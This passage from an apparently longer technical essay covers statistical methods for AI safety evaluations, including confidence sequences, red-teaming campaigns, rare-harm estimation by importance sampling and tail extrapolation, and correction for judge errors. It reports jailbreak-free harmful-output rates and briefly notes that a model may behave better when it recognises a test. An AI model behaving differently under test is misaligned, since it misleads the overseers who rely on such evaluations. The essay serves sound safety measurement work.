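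Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, stress that Robbins' intervals depend on the data only through the likelihood. The intervals therefore obey the likelihood principle, and they control the error rate even when the stopping rule is unknown. If two evaluators test the same model with independent data, their 95% intervals will overlap at least 90% of the time, even if they use different weight functions.

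The cost is width, and it depends on the weight function:

| Result | Fixed-plan 95% upper limit | Confidence sequence, uniform weights | Confidence sequence, Beta(1, 999) weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 520 | 0.57% | 1.76% | 0.65% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.57% | 3.64% | 2.18% |
| 12 in 400 | 4.8% | 7.3% | 10.5% |

Beta(1, 999) has a mean of 0.1%. When the model is that safe, constant monitoring adds few trials. With Beta(1, 999), 327 clean trials are enough to bring the upper limit below 1%, compared with 299 under a fixed plan and 984 with uniform weights. When the model is much worse than expected, as in the last row, Beta(1, 999) gives a very wide interval, but its guarantee still holds. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, using Beta(1, 999) as the prior could pull the limit below the true rate, but here a bad choice only increases the number of trials needed.

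Pace and Salvan describe overcoverage as the drawback of confidence sequences. At any single large sample size, the interval contains the true rate almost 100% of the time, because the 5% error allowance is shared across all sample sizes. Howard and colleagues report that one of their sequences stays less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

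Simpler formulas are much worse for rare harms. Applied to yes-or-no results, the closed formula that Howard and colleagues give as an example is

estimate ± 0.85 √((log log 2n + 0.72 log(10.4/0.05)) / n)

With 520 trials, this is ±9.0 percentage points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests claims about the inner workings of models, divides the permitted 5% error among all possible looks, allowing 3.0% at the first trial and less at each later one. That gives ±12.7 points after 520 trials. Both formulas allow for the variance of a 50% rate, so the error bars don't get narrower when harm is rare.

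### Monitoring language-model evaluations

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured how repeatedly checking a leaderboard affects the error rate of its rank intervals. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the rankings 200 times during each run. Standard 95% rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the underlying test. With a single planned check, they were wrong in less than 4% of runs. The anytime-valid method was wrong in 1.6% of runs, even with 200 checks.

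Monitoring can also reduce computation. Using real results from 395 models, Khosravi and Huo stopped evaluating each model once it was clear whether it belonged in the top three. This took 6.2% of the computation needed for the full MMLU benchmark, a large multiple-choice exam. Their method requires a fixed set of questions in random order, because early results would be misleading if the easy questions came first.

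*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a tolerated failure rate, sampling responses to a prompt until the whole interval lies above or below that rate. It uses the simple kind of formula, so showing that a failure rate is below 1% would take about 32,000 responses without a failure, roughly a hundred times as many as Robbins' method with Beta(1, 999) weights. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) considers when to declare a rate practically zero. If evaluators wait until a 95% confidence sequence lies entirely below a chosen small threshold, the chance that they ever declare this falsely is at most 5%.

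### Choosing which prompts to repeat

Evaluators can use early results to decide which prompts to sample next. Longjohn and colleagues tried this in the study that measured refusals on JailbreakBench. They wanted to estimate the number of prompts on which a model's probability of some behaviour exceeds a threshold. At each step, their algorithm chose the prompt whose next output should most reduce the variance of that number. They compared this with cycling through the prompts in order, over 1,000 runs with a budget of 50 outputs per prompt.

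For preferences between two models on 80 prompts, the adaptive methods reduced the variance faster than cycling did. Their estimates were fairly stable after about 35 outputs per prompt on average, while the estimate from cycling was still falling at 50. For refusals, Longjohn and colleagues found no significant advantage. The model nearly always refused most of the prompts, so most needed about the same amount of checking. In simulations, adaptive sampling helped when half the prompts clearly failed the threshold, since the algorithm could stop sampling those. It made little difference when only five in a hundred fell just short. Safety evaluations of well-trained models will often resemble the second case.

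Adaptive sampling makes a simple average misleading. In the earlier example, ten of 200 prompts have a harm probability of 0.5 and the other 190 have 0.001, so the harm rate for the set is 2.6%. If an algorithm sends half of all outputs to the ten dangerous prompts, about 25% of the outputs will be harmful.

The usual correction is to weight each output by the inverse of its chance of selection. Let N be the number of prompts and q the probability of choosing a given prompt. Each harmful output then counts 1/(Nq), and the estimate is the average of these values over all outputs. Here, q is 0.05 for each dangerous prompt and 0.0026 for each of the others, so a harmful output counts 0.1 in the first case and 1.9 in the second:

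0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 × 1.9 ≈ 0.026

Averaging the outputs for each prompt and then averaging over prompts can still give a biased estimate if earlier outputs determine which prompts are sampled again. Suppose an evaluator samples every prompt once and takes a second output only if the first was harmful. For a prompt with a harm probability of 0.5, the average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375. Retrying only the harmless outputs would give 0.625. A Bayesian posterior needs no correction for the selection rule if the rule used only recorded results and the model for the outputs is right.

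*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines inverse weighting with confidence sequences and predictions based on earlier models' results. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes gave better results than the adaptive rules. When a rule almost never selects some questions, the weights on those questions become very large, and the confidence sequence must stay wide to allow for them.

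### A campaign is one trial

In adaptive red teaming, a person or program tries to provoke harm and changes tactics after each response. Kaur argues that the whole campaign then counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the last. An independent repetition requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

Suppose that five independent campaigns of 200 probes each find no harm. An analyst who counts 1,000 independent trials would report an upper limit of 0.30%. With the campaign as the trial, the upper limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is

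1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same reduction from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five failures would divide the odds by less than eight.

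To measure the first of these success rates, evaluators need to run the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

A campaign's success rate isn't the rate of harm in ordinary use. If each probe had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a campaign of 200 probes would succeed 63% of the time, while a user who sent one such probe would have a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful output. Most users send no such probes. Kaur also points out that a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking the test prompts to real requests.

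### Twenty categories of harm

Safety reports often give a separate result for each category, such as hacking, weapons or self-harm. If 20 independent bounds each have exactly 95% coverage, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The 64% figure assumes that each category's harm rate is just high enough for its bound to fail 5% of the time. The true chance may be lower, because a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound from 520 trials can't fail in a category whose harm rate is below 0.57%.

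The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of bounds. With 20 bounds, each has 99.75% confidence, and the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, whether or not the categories are independent. For a category with 520 clean trials, the correction raises the upper limit on the harm rate from 0.57% to 1.15%. Getting back to 0.57% would take 1,040 clean trials in each category.

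For hypothesis tests, Holm's method is less wasteful. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't small enough. Chandrahas applied it to published MMLU scores for nine models, correcting for all 36 comparisons between pairs of models instead of only the eight between neighbours in the ranking. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, although a standard calculation without it gives significant results for all three. Similarly, a developer who tests 20 categories and reports five has to correct for 20.

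Each 95% credible limit has a 95% posterior probability of holding, however many others the analyst calculates, so Bayesians sometimes say that they need no such correction. But if the 20 posteriors are independent, the probability that all 20 limits hold is only 36%, so a claim about every category at once still needs wider limits.

A hierarchical model helps with a different problem, which is that extreme results tend to be partly luck. If 20 categories all have a true harm rate of 1% and each is tested with 520 prompts, the worst will typically show about ten harmful outputs and the best only one or two. The model moves these estimates towards the average, which is called partial pooling, whereas Bonferroni and Holm corrections do not change them.

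In a safety evaluation, the worst category may be the one that matters most, and pooling can hide it. Suppose 19 categories are clean and the last has 5 harmful outputs in 520, a rate of 0.96%. The estimate for that category depends on the shared distribution:

| Shared distribution | Mean | Estimate for the category with five harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 199.9) | 0.05% | 0.71% |
| Beta(1, 1999) | 0.05% | 0.24% |

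Beta(0.1, 199.9) allows a few categories to be far worse than the rest. The 20 results are about a hundred times as probable under it as under Beta(1, 1999), which hides the problem, so an analyst who fits the distribution to the data should prefer Beta(0.1, 199.9). But with only one bad category, the fit depends heavily on that category, and a strong prior could override it. An analyst who already has reason to think that one category, such as hacking, is unlike the others should model it separately.

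## How can a rate too low to observe be estimated?

Counting harmful outputs becomes very expensive when harm is rare. If the harm rate is θ, then n independent trials produce nθ harmful outputs on average. The standard error of the estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

√(θ(1 − θ)/n) / θ ≈ 1/√(nθ)

A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 harmful outputs. At a rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million trials. For a rate of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give a figure of about 100 billion trials in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

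When harm is very rare, a small test usually finds none, which gives only an upper limit on the rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the estimate is then almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. OpenAI's simulations of deployment have the same weakness and lose resolution when events are rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). Rates too low to observe in testing can still matter for a model that answers a billion requests a day.

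### Drawing from a second distribution

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second distribution, q, in which harm is more common than in the model's own distribution, p. Each harmful output y then counts as its weight, p(y)/q(y), instead of as one. Harmless outputs count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all n draws:

estimate = (1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the judge labels the output harmful and 0 otherwise. The correction for adaptively chosen prompts in the previous section used the same idea. For a language model, the probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so anyone who has the token probabilities under both distributions can calculate the weights.

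The estimate is unbiased because q cancels when we average one term over all possible draws:

Σ q(y) × h(y) × p(y)/q(y) = Σ p(y) × h(y) = θ

The proof requires only that q can produce every harmful output that p can. It doesn't establish how far a single run's estimate will be from the average.

An ideal q would produce nothing but harmful outputs and would multiply all their probabilities by the same factor, 1/θ. Every weight would then equal θ, and one draw would give the exact answer. Building this distribution requires knowing θ, so evaluators have to approximate it. Yang and colleagues show what an approximation costs:

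variance of the estimate = (θ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The quantity r is the share of draws from q that are harmful. D measures how unevenly q raises the probabilities of different harmful outputs, and is zero if q raises them all by the same factor. If harmful outputs are common under q, the first term is no longer a problem, but the second can still be enormous.

### A precise estimate that is usually wrong

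Suppose a model can produce two kinds of harmful output, A and B, and the second distribution makes A very common but hardly changes how often B occurs.

| Kind of output | Probability under the model | Probability under the second distribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind A | 0.005% | 50% | 0.0001 |
| Harmful, kind B | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 49.99% | Counts as zero |

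The true harm rate is 0.01%. Evaluators draw 500 outputs from the second distribution. The chance that none is of kind B is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. In such a run, about 250 outputs are of kind A, and the evaluators calculate

estimate ≈ 250 × 0.0001 / 500 = 0.005%

standard error ≈ 0.0001 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.00022%

The resulting 95% interval runs from about 0.0046% to 0.0054%. It looks very precise, but it is centred on half the true rate.

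In most of the remaining runs, a single output of kind B turns up. It adds 0.5/500, or 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate jumps to about 0.105%, ten times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, which is how the method can be unbiased and still be wrong nearly every time. The actual standard error is 0.022%, a hundred times the one that the typical run reports, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 5% of runs. (Counting 500 of the model's own outputs would have a standard error of 0.045%, so importance sampling does halve the error here, but it also hides it.)

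The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, doesn't reveal the problem. Analysts calculate it from the weights. It equals the number of harmful outputs if all their weights are the same and falls as the weights become more uneven. In the typical run, every harmful output is of kind A, so the effective sample size is 100% of the number observed. It would be 0.08% if averaged properly over the second distribution. Yang and colleagues warn that unobserved kinds of harm can make the mismatch arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size remains high.

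A guaranteed upper limit would require a maximum possible weight, W. If a given kind of harm never appears in n draws from the second distribution, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n under that distribution, and so about 3W/n under the model. In the example, W is 0.5 and the limit is 0.3%, which is thirty times the true harm rate and only a factor of two lower than the limit from 500 clean outputs of the model itself.

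Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling mostly on harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular word fragment, because they could calculate those probabilities accurately another way. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct counting. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small older model, the error bound that contained 95% of repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is good for 128 samples, but a run like the typical one above would lead an evaluator to conclude that the estimate was far more precise.

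### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful answers. To show how much a single output can miss, they first took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and sampled 10,000 outputs to each request from five openly available models, without any jailbreak. A language model judged the outputs.

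| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With repeated sampling, the number of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully rose from about 5 to about 232. It answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but had answered more by 1,000 samples per request.

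The 74.0% is the share of requests with at least one output judged harmful in 10,000, not a harm rate per output. A request with a harm rate of only 0.01% has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in that many. The last column is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless outputs, 63% of safe requests would be counted there as having produced a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

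To estimate each request's harm rate with fewer samples, the researchers sampled from a modified version of each model that complied more often. They blended this version with the original so that it could produce anything the original could, and tuned it on a tenth of the requests to reduce the variance of the estimates. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples of the original model. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a harm rate of around 0.01%. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

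The agreement is convincing at harm rates around 0.1%, where 10,000 direct samples produce about ten harmful outputs. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for a count of ten is 0.048% to 0.18%. At a rate of 0.01%, the direct count is about one, and the interval for a count of one is 0.00025% to 0.056%, which spans a factor of more than 200. An importance-sampling estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and still fall within that interval. Angell and colleagues note that the direct estimates are less reliable for very low rates. They also excluded requests with a direct count of zero, which removes most of the requests whose true rate was far below 0.01%.

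Some published estimates are far too low to check by direct counting. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful answers was 5 × 10⁻¹², while the highest estimate among 25 paraphrases of the same request was 0.15%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but a check with fresh direct samples confirms that wording matters a great deal. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 attempts to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The check does not confirm that any particular rate is as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

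Importance sampling assumes that the second model produces the same kinds of harm as the original, but it doesn't assume a shape for the tail of the distribution. The procedure gives a point estimate for each request, and a standard error calculated from the observed weights wouldn't account for any kind of harm that the second model rarely produces. A Bayesian could put a prior on that missing part, but the run would provide little data to update it. Repeating the estimate with a differently constructed second model would be more informative, because the two models used for sampling are less likely to miss the same outputs.

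### Reaching a rare event in steps

Eshra and colleagues avoid the need for a second model by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose that 10% of prompts produce a response above some level of severity, that 10% of those produce one above a higher level, and so on. After six steps, the probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Each factor is easy to estimate. If the samples at every step were independent, the squared relative errors would add up, and 5,400 samples per step would give a relative standard error of √(6 × 9/5,400), or 10%. The six steps would take 32,400 samples in total, instead of 100 million.

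In practice, the estimate is less accurate than it would be with independent samples. The algorithm finds prompts above the next level by making small changes to prompts that have already reached the current one, so the samples are correlated, and it can overlook severe prompts that look nothing like the ones it started from. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, because a judge that only labels responses "harmful" or "harmless" provides no intermediate levels. Eshra and colleagues used the length and repetitiveness of responses. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and say that their results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

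### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

When even the second distribution or the chain can't produce the event, analysts can fit a curve to the results they have and extend it. Wu and Hilton compared this approach with importance sampling on small language models. The event was a particular token being the model's most probable next token, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They established those probabilities with about four billion samples and gave each method only 65,536 model calls.

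In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling and extrapolation both beat direct counting, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. The better of their two extrapolation methods splits the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so that it can recombine n samples into n² artificial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, which can bias the estimate. More artificial samples would not remove this bias, and an error bar based on their number would not include it. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's raw estimates using events with known probabilities, but an evaluator of a harm too rare to observe wouldn't have such events.

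Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts. Each prompt has its own harm probability, x, which may be tiny. The most dangerous prompt among 100,000 will usually have a higher x than the most dangerous among 1,000, and they forecast how much higher. The steps are:

1. Estimate x for every prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, s = −log(−log x), which rises as x rises.
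3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high: log(share) = a × s + b.
4. Set the share to 1/n and solve for s. Converted back to x, this is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which makes the line straight far enough out in the tail. They motivate this choice mainly by analogy with how a model's loss falls predictably during training.

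On this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log₁₀ x by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an x of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has an x of at least 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ x falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is three quarters. For one prompt in 10,000 it is 2.25, which gives an x of at least 0.56%, and for one in 100,000 it is 1.69, which gives at least 2.1%.

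### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several Claude models. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these tests, x was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities but misses other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing this proxy with their own estimates.

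When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the last two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold, because the 72% were each off by at most one order of magnitude.

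The forecasts underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, so they usually erred in the safer direction, by overestimating. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Concentrating on the ten highest scores therefore improves the forecasts.

A smaller test came closer to measuring actual harm by sampling outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether they contained a key ingredient or step. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In cases where no evaluation prompt had more than a 50% chance of eliciting the ingredient or step but a deployment prompt did, the forecast was also above 50% three quarters of the time. The higher probabilities made forecasting easier, since a forecast of 30% can't be too low by more than a factor of 3.3.

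Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers each of n prompts once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to produce a harmful output.

The deployments Jones and colleagues studied were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations. The prompts for both came from the same source, so the results don't cover a change in what users ask. The forecasts are single numbers, and Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to add uncertainty estimates, test which extreme-value family fits, and model whether the evaluation has reached the tail.

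Until then, the record of past forecasts can serve as a rough error bar. A developer could report a range from a tenth of the forecast to ten times the forecast, and say that such ranges contained the true value in 72% of past tests. This percentage comes from actual forecasts, so it is the kind of long-run frequency that Berger recommends, but it applies only to similar behaviours and to extrapolations of a similar length.

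### When the tail has a different shape

A conventional interval for the slope of the fitted line would assume that the line is straight, so it would leave out the error that probably matters most. The three extreme-value families can be written as one formula with a shape parameter, ξ (xi). Let u be the score that 1% of prompts exceed and σ a measure of spread:

share of prompts above s = 0.01 × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

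As ξ approaches zero, this becomes the straight line. A negative ξ means scores have a ceiling, and a positive ξ means the tail is heavier than the line implies. The table keeps u and σ from the worked example and changes only ξ.

| Shape | Exceeded by 1 prompt in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.3 | 0.01% | 0.056% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| ξ = 0, the straight line | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.56% | 2.1% |
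| ξ = 0.3 | 0.01% | 0.23% | 7.0% | 60% |

An evaluation with 1,000 prompts could hardly distinguish these shapes. Their forecasts for a one-in-1,000 prompt differ by a factor of four, but the evaluation contains only about one such prompt. If analysts estimated the shape parameter ξ from the ten highest scores, the standard error would be roughly 1/√10, or 0.32. Yet for a one-in-100,000 prompt, the forecasts range from almost never working to working more often than not.

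Some uncertainty would remain even if the straight line were exactly right, because the worst of 100,000 prompts varies from one deployment to another. With the line in the example, the worst prompt would have an x between 1.0% and 8.6% in 95% of deployments. An error bar that included only this variation would be far too narrow if the line's shape might be wrong.

In a Bayesian analysis, ξ has a prior like any other unknown, and the forecast averages over its posterior. Suppose that after the evaluation an analyst gives the three shapes in the table probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The straight line still gives the middle forecast, 2.1%, but there is a one-in-four chance that one prompt in 100,000 has an x of at least 60%. A developer who saw only the 2.1% would not know that this possibility had not been ruled out.

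Frequentists can also treat ξ as unknown and calculate an interval that allows for this uncertainty. With only ten scores, that interval would be very wide, and the usual large-sample formulas might not be accurate. The Bayesian interval could be narrower, but only because of the prior on ξ. The best source for that prior would be the values of ξ estimated for other behaviours. For example, a hierarchical model could combine the results for the 19 substances that Jones and colleagues tested.

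A prior of this kind is limited by the range of data behind it. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to deployments with billions of prompts, since that needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. In the worked example, the straight line gives 29% for one prompt in a billion, while the curve with a ceiling gives 0.23%. Averaging over ξ would include that disagreement in the error bar, but it would not account for a tail that changes shape beyond the largest test, because all three curves extend the pattern in the top 1% indefinitely.

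## Which errors does no interval cover by itself?

The intervals so far describe sampling error, which shrinks as evaluators add trials. Bias doesn't shrink. If the judge mislabels outputs, the prompts differ from real requests, or the model behaves better when it recognises a test, more trials give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity:

average squared error = variance + bias²

The variance falls towards zero as the number of trials grows, and the bias stays where it was.

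### When the judge is wrong

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. If the true harm rate is p, the share of outputs that the judge flags is

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, this is

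0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0109, or 1.09%

The judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless outputs, but harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. As a result, only about one flag in twelve is correct, and the observed rate is eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. The Wilson interval runs from 0.90% to 1.31% with 10,000 outputs and from 1.07% to 1.11% with a million. Both intervals exclude the true rate, and a larger sample makes this more certain because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

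Some real judges are much worse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested a harmful-or-not judge on benign prompts, where every flag is an error, and the judge flagged 61% to 70% of responses across four models. In effect, it was detecting whether the model had refused. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), switching judges changed a Gemini model's measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. With 2,376 independent responses, the number used to compare the judges on refusals, the sampling interval around 6.4% would extend only about one percentage point either side. The judges agreed on 97.9% of those refusal labels, so they differed mainly over which non-refusals were unsafe. One difference between prompt versions changed much less when the judge changed, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points, which suggests that a judge's errors can affect comparisons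 less than they affect rates.

### Correcting the count

If evaluators know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this Rogan-Gladen correction for imperfect diagnostic tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. In the example, the correction gives (0.0109 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

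Evaluators also have to estimate the specificity, and at low harm rates a tiny error in that estimate can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the true specificity were 99% but they estimated it at 98.9%, the corrected rate would be negative. If they estimated it at 99.2%, the corrected rate would be 0.32%.

Suppose they check the judge on 1,000 outputs that people have labelled harmless, and it wrongly flags ten. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.48% to 1.83%, and putting those limits into the correction gives a harm rate between zero and 0.68%. They could do slightly better by ignoring the judge and having people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from the model, since finding one harmful output would give an upper limit of 0.56%. Estimating a 99% specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human labels.

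The correction works better for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. GPT-5.4, the judge, matched the human label on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To include the uncertainty from these small samples in the interval, the researchers redrew the sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds. This is sensible, but if the judge had made no errors on the 94 dissimilar pairs, every round would have used a specificity of exactly 100%, for the same reason that the clean AdvBench result had an interval of zero width.

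The researchers also had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when developers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. The denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, measures how well the judge separates the two classes. The smaller it is, the more a mismatch between models distorts the corrected rate. For answers to biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on this measure with one model and 0.38 with another. Reusing error rates for biology answers could make the more accurate model look worse with high statistical confidence.

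When harm rates are low, correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on another model is risky, even if the judge is good. Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 0.1%, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the first model's harmless outputs and 1.5% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. Correcting both with the judge's error rates on the first model gives estimates of 0.1% for the first model and 0.66% for the second.

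When the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, argues that a 0% judge rate can't bound the true rate without independent human data. Those data are needed to estimate the judge's sensitivity. After 520 outputs with no flags, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57% divided by the sensitivity, which gives 0.64% at 90% sensitivity and 2.9% at 20%. The judge in that study recognised about a fifth of the failure patterns. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, it could be zero, in which case the 520 outputs don't bound the harm rate.

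### Using human labels directly

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores every output, people label a random subset, and the analyst uses the subset to correct the judge's average:

estimate = human rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the subset)

The weight λ is 1 in the basic version. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ from the data, so that a useless judge gets a weight near zero. Suppose the judge flags 109 of 10,000 outputs, and 11 of the 1,000 outputs that people also label. If people find one harmful output among the 1,000, the basic version's estimate is 0.1% + (1.09% − 1.1%), or 0.09%.

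The judge doesn't have to be unbiased, because the human labels measure its bias on this particular model. How much it helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones:

effective human labels = labels / (1 − ρ²(1 − labels/outputs))

For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, ρ² is about 0.73 when the harm rate is 5%, and 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's are about as informative as 2,900 human labels alone. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same judge has a ρ² of only 0.07, and the equivalent number falls to about 1,070, so nearly all the information comes from the human labels.

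A better use of the same 1,000 labels is to read all 109 flagged outputs and a random 891 of the rest. That settles how many flags are correct. But even if none of the 891 are harmful, the rate of harm the judge missed could still be as high as 0.33%.

### What the evalstats study found

PPI is the basis of evalstats, the Python package that Arawjo presented in September 2026 together with the simulations of interval methods described earlier. He built PPI versions of nine standard significance tests and tried each on 2,046 simulated scenarios in which the compared groups didn't differ, with 200 datasets per scenario. The scenarios varied the judge's bias and noise, the number of outputs, the number of human labels and the type of score. The PPI versions found a false difference about 5% of the time, as intended. The same tests run on raw judge scores often had a much higher rate of false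 differences.

Arawjo found that raw judge scores can produce the most false positives when the judge agrees closely with people, even though researchers usually cite high agreement to defend such scores. For scores on a 1-to-5 scale, the false-positive rate peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect", and returned to 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random noise. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but the rate was still about 37% in one case where Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81.

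He also gives an example with real data. Six language models graded 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and he averaged their grades. Trained raters had scored all the essays, but the analysis used only 30 human scores per topic. Kappa was 0.66, or "substantial agreement". The raw judge scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the full set of human scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After PPI correction, the p-value was 0.31. He repeated the correction with 300 random selections of essays, and 5.0% of them gave a significant result.

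Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per condition and says a judge with ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using. Our judge's ρ² is well below that at a 0.1% harm rate. Thirty labels would be far too few at that rate, since 97% of such samples would include no harmful output. If the judge matches every human label in such a sample, PPI treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo acknowledges this gap in the software and suggests adding one imaginary false positive and one imaginary false negative to the labelled set, which is much like adding a prior.

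### A prior on the judge

A fully Bayesian analysis treats the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns:

flagged outputs ~ Binomial(trials, Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

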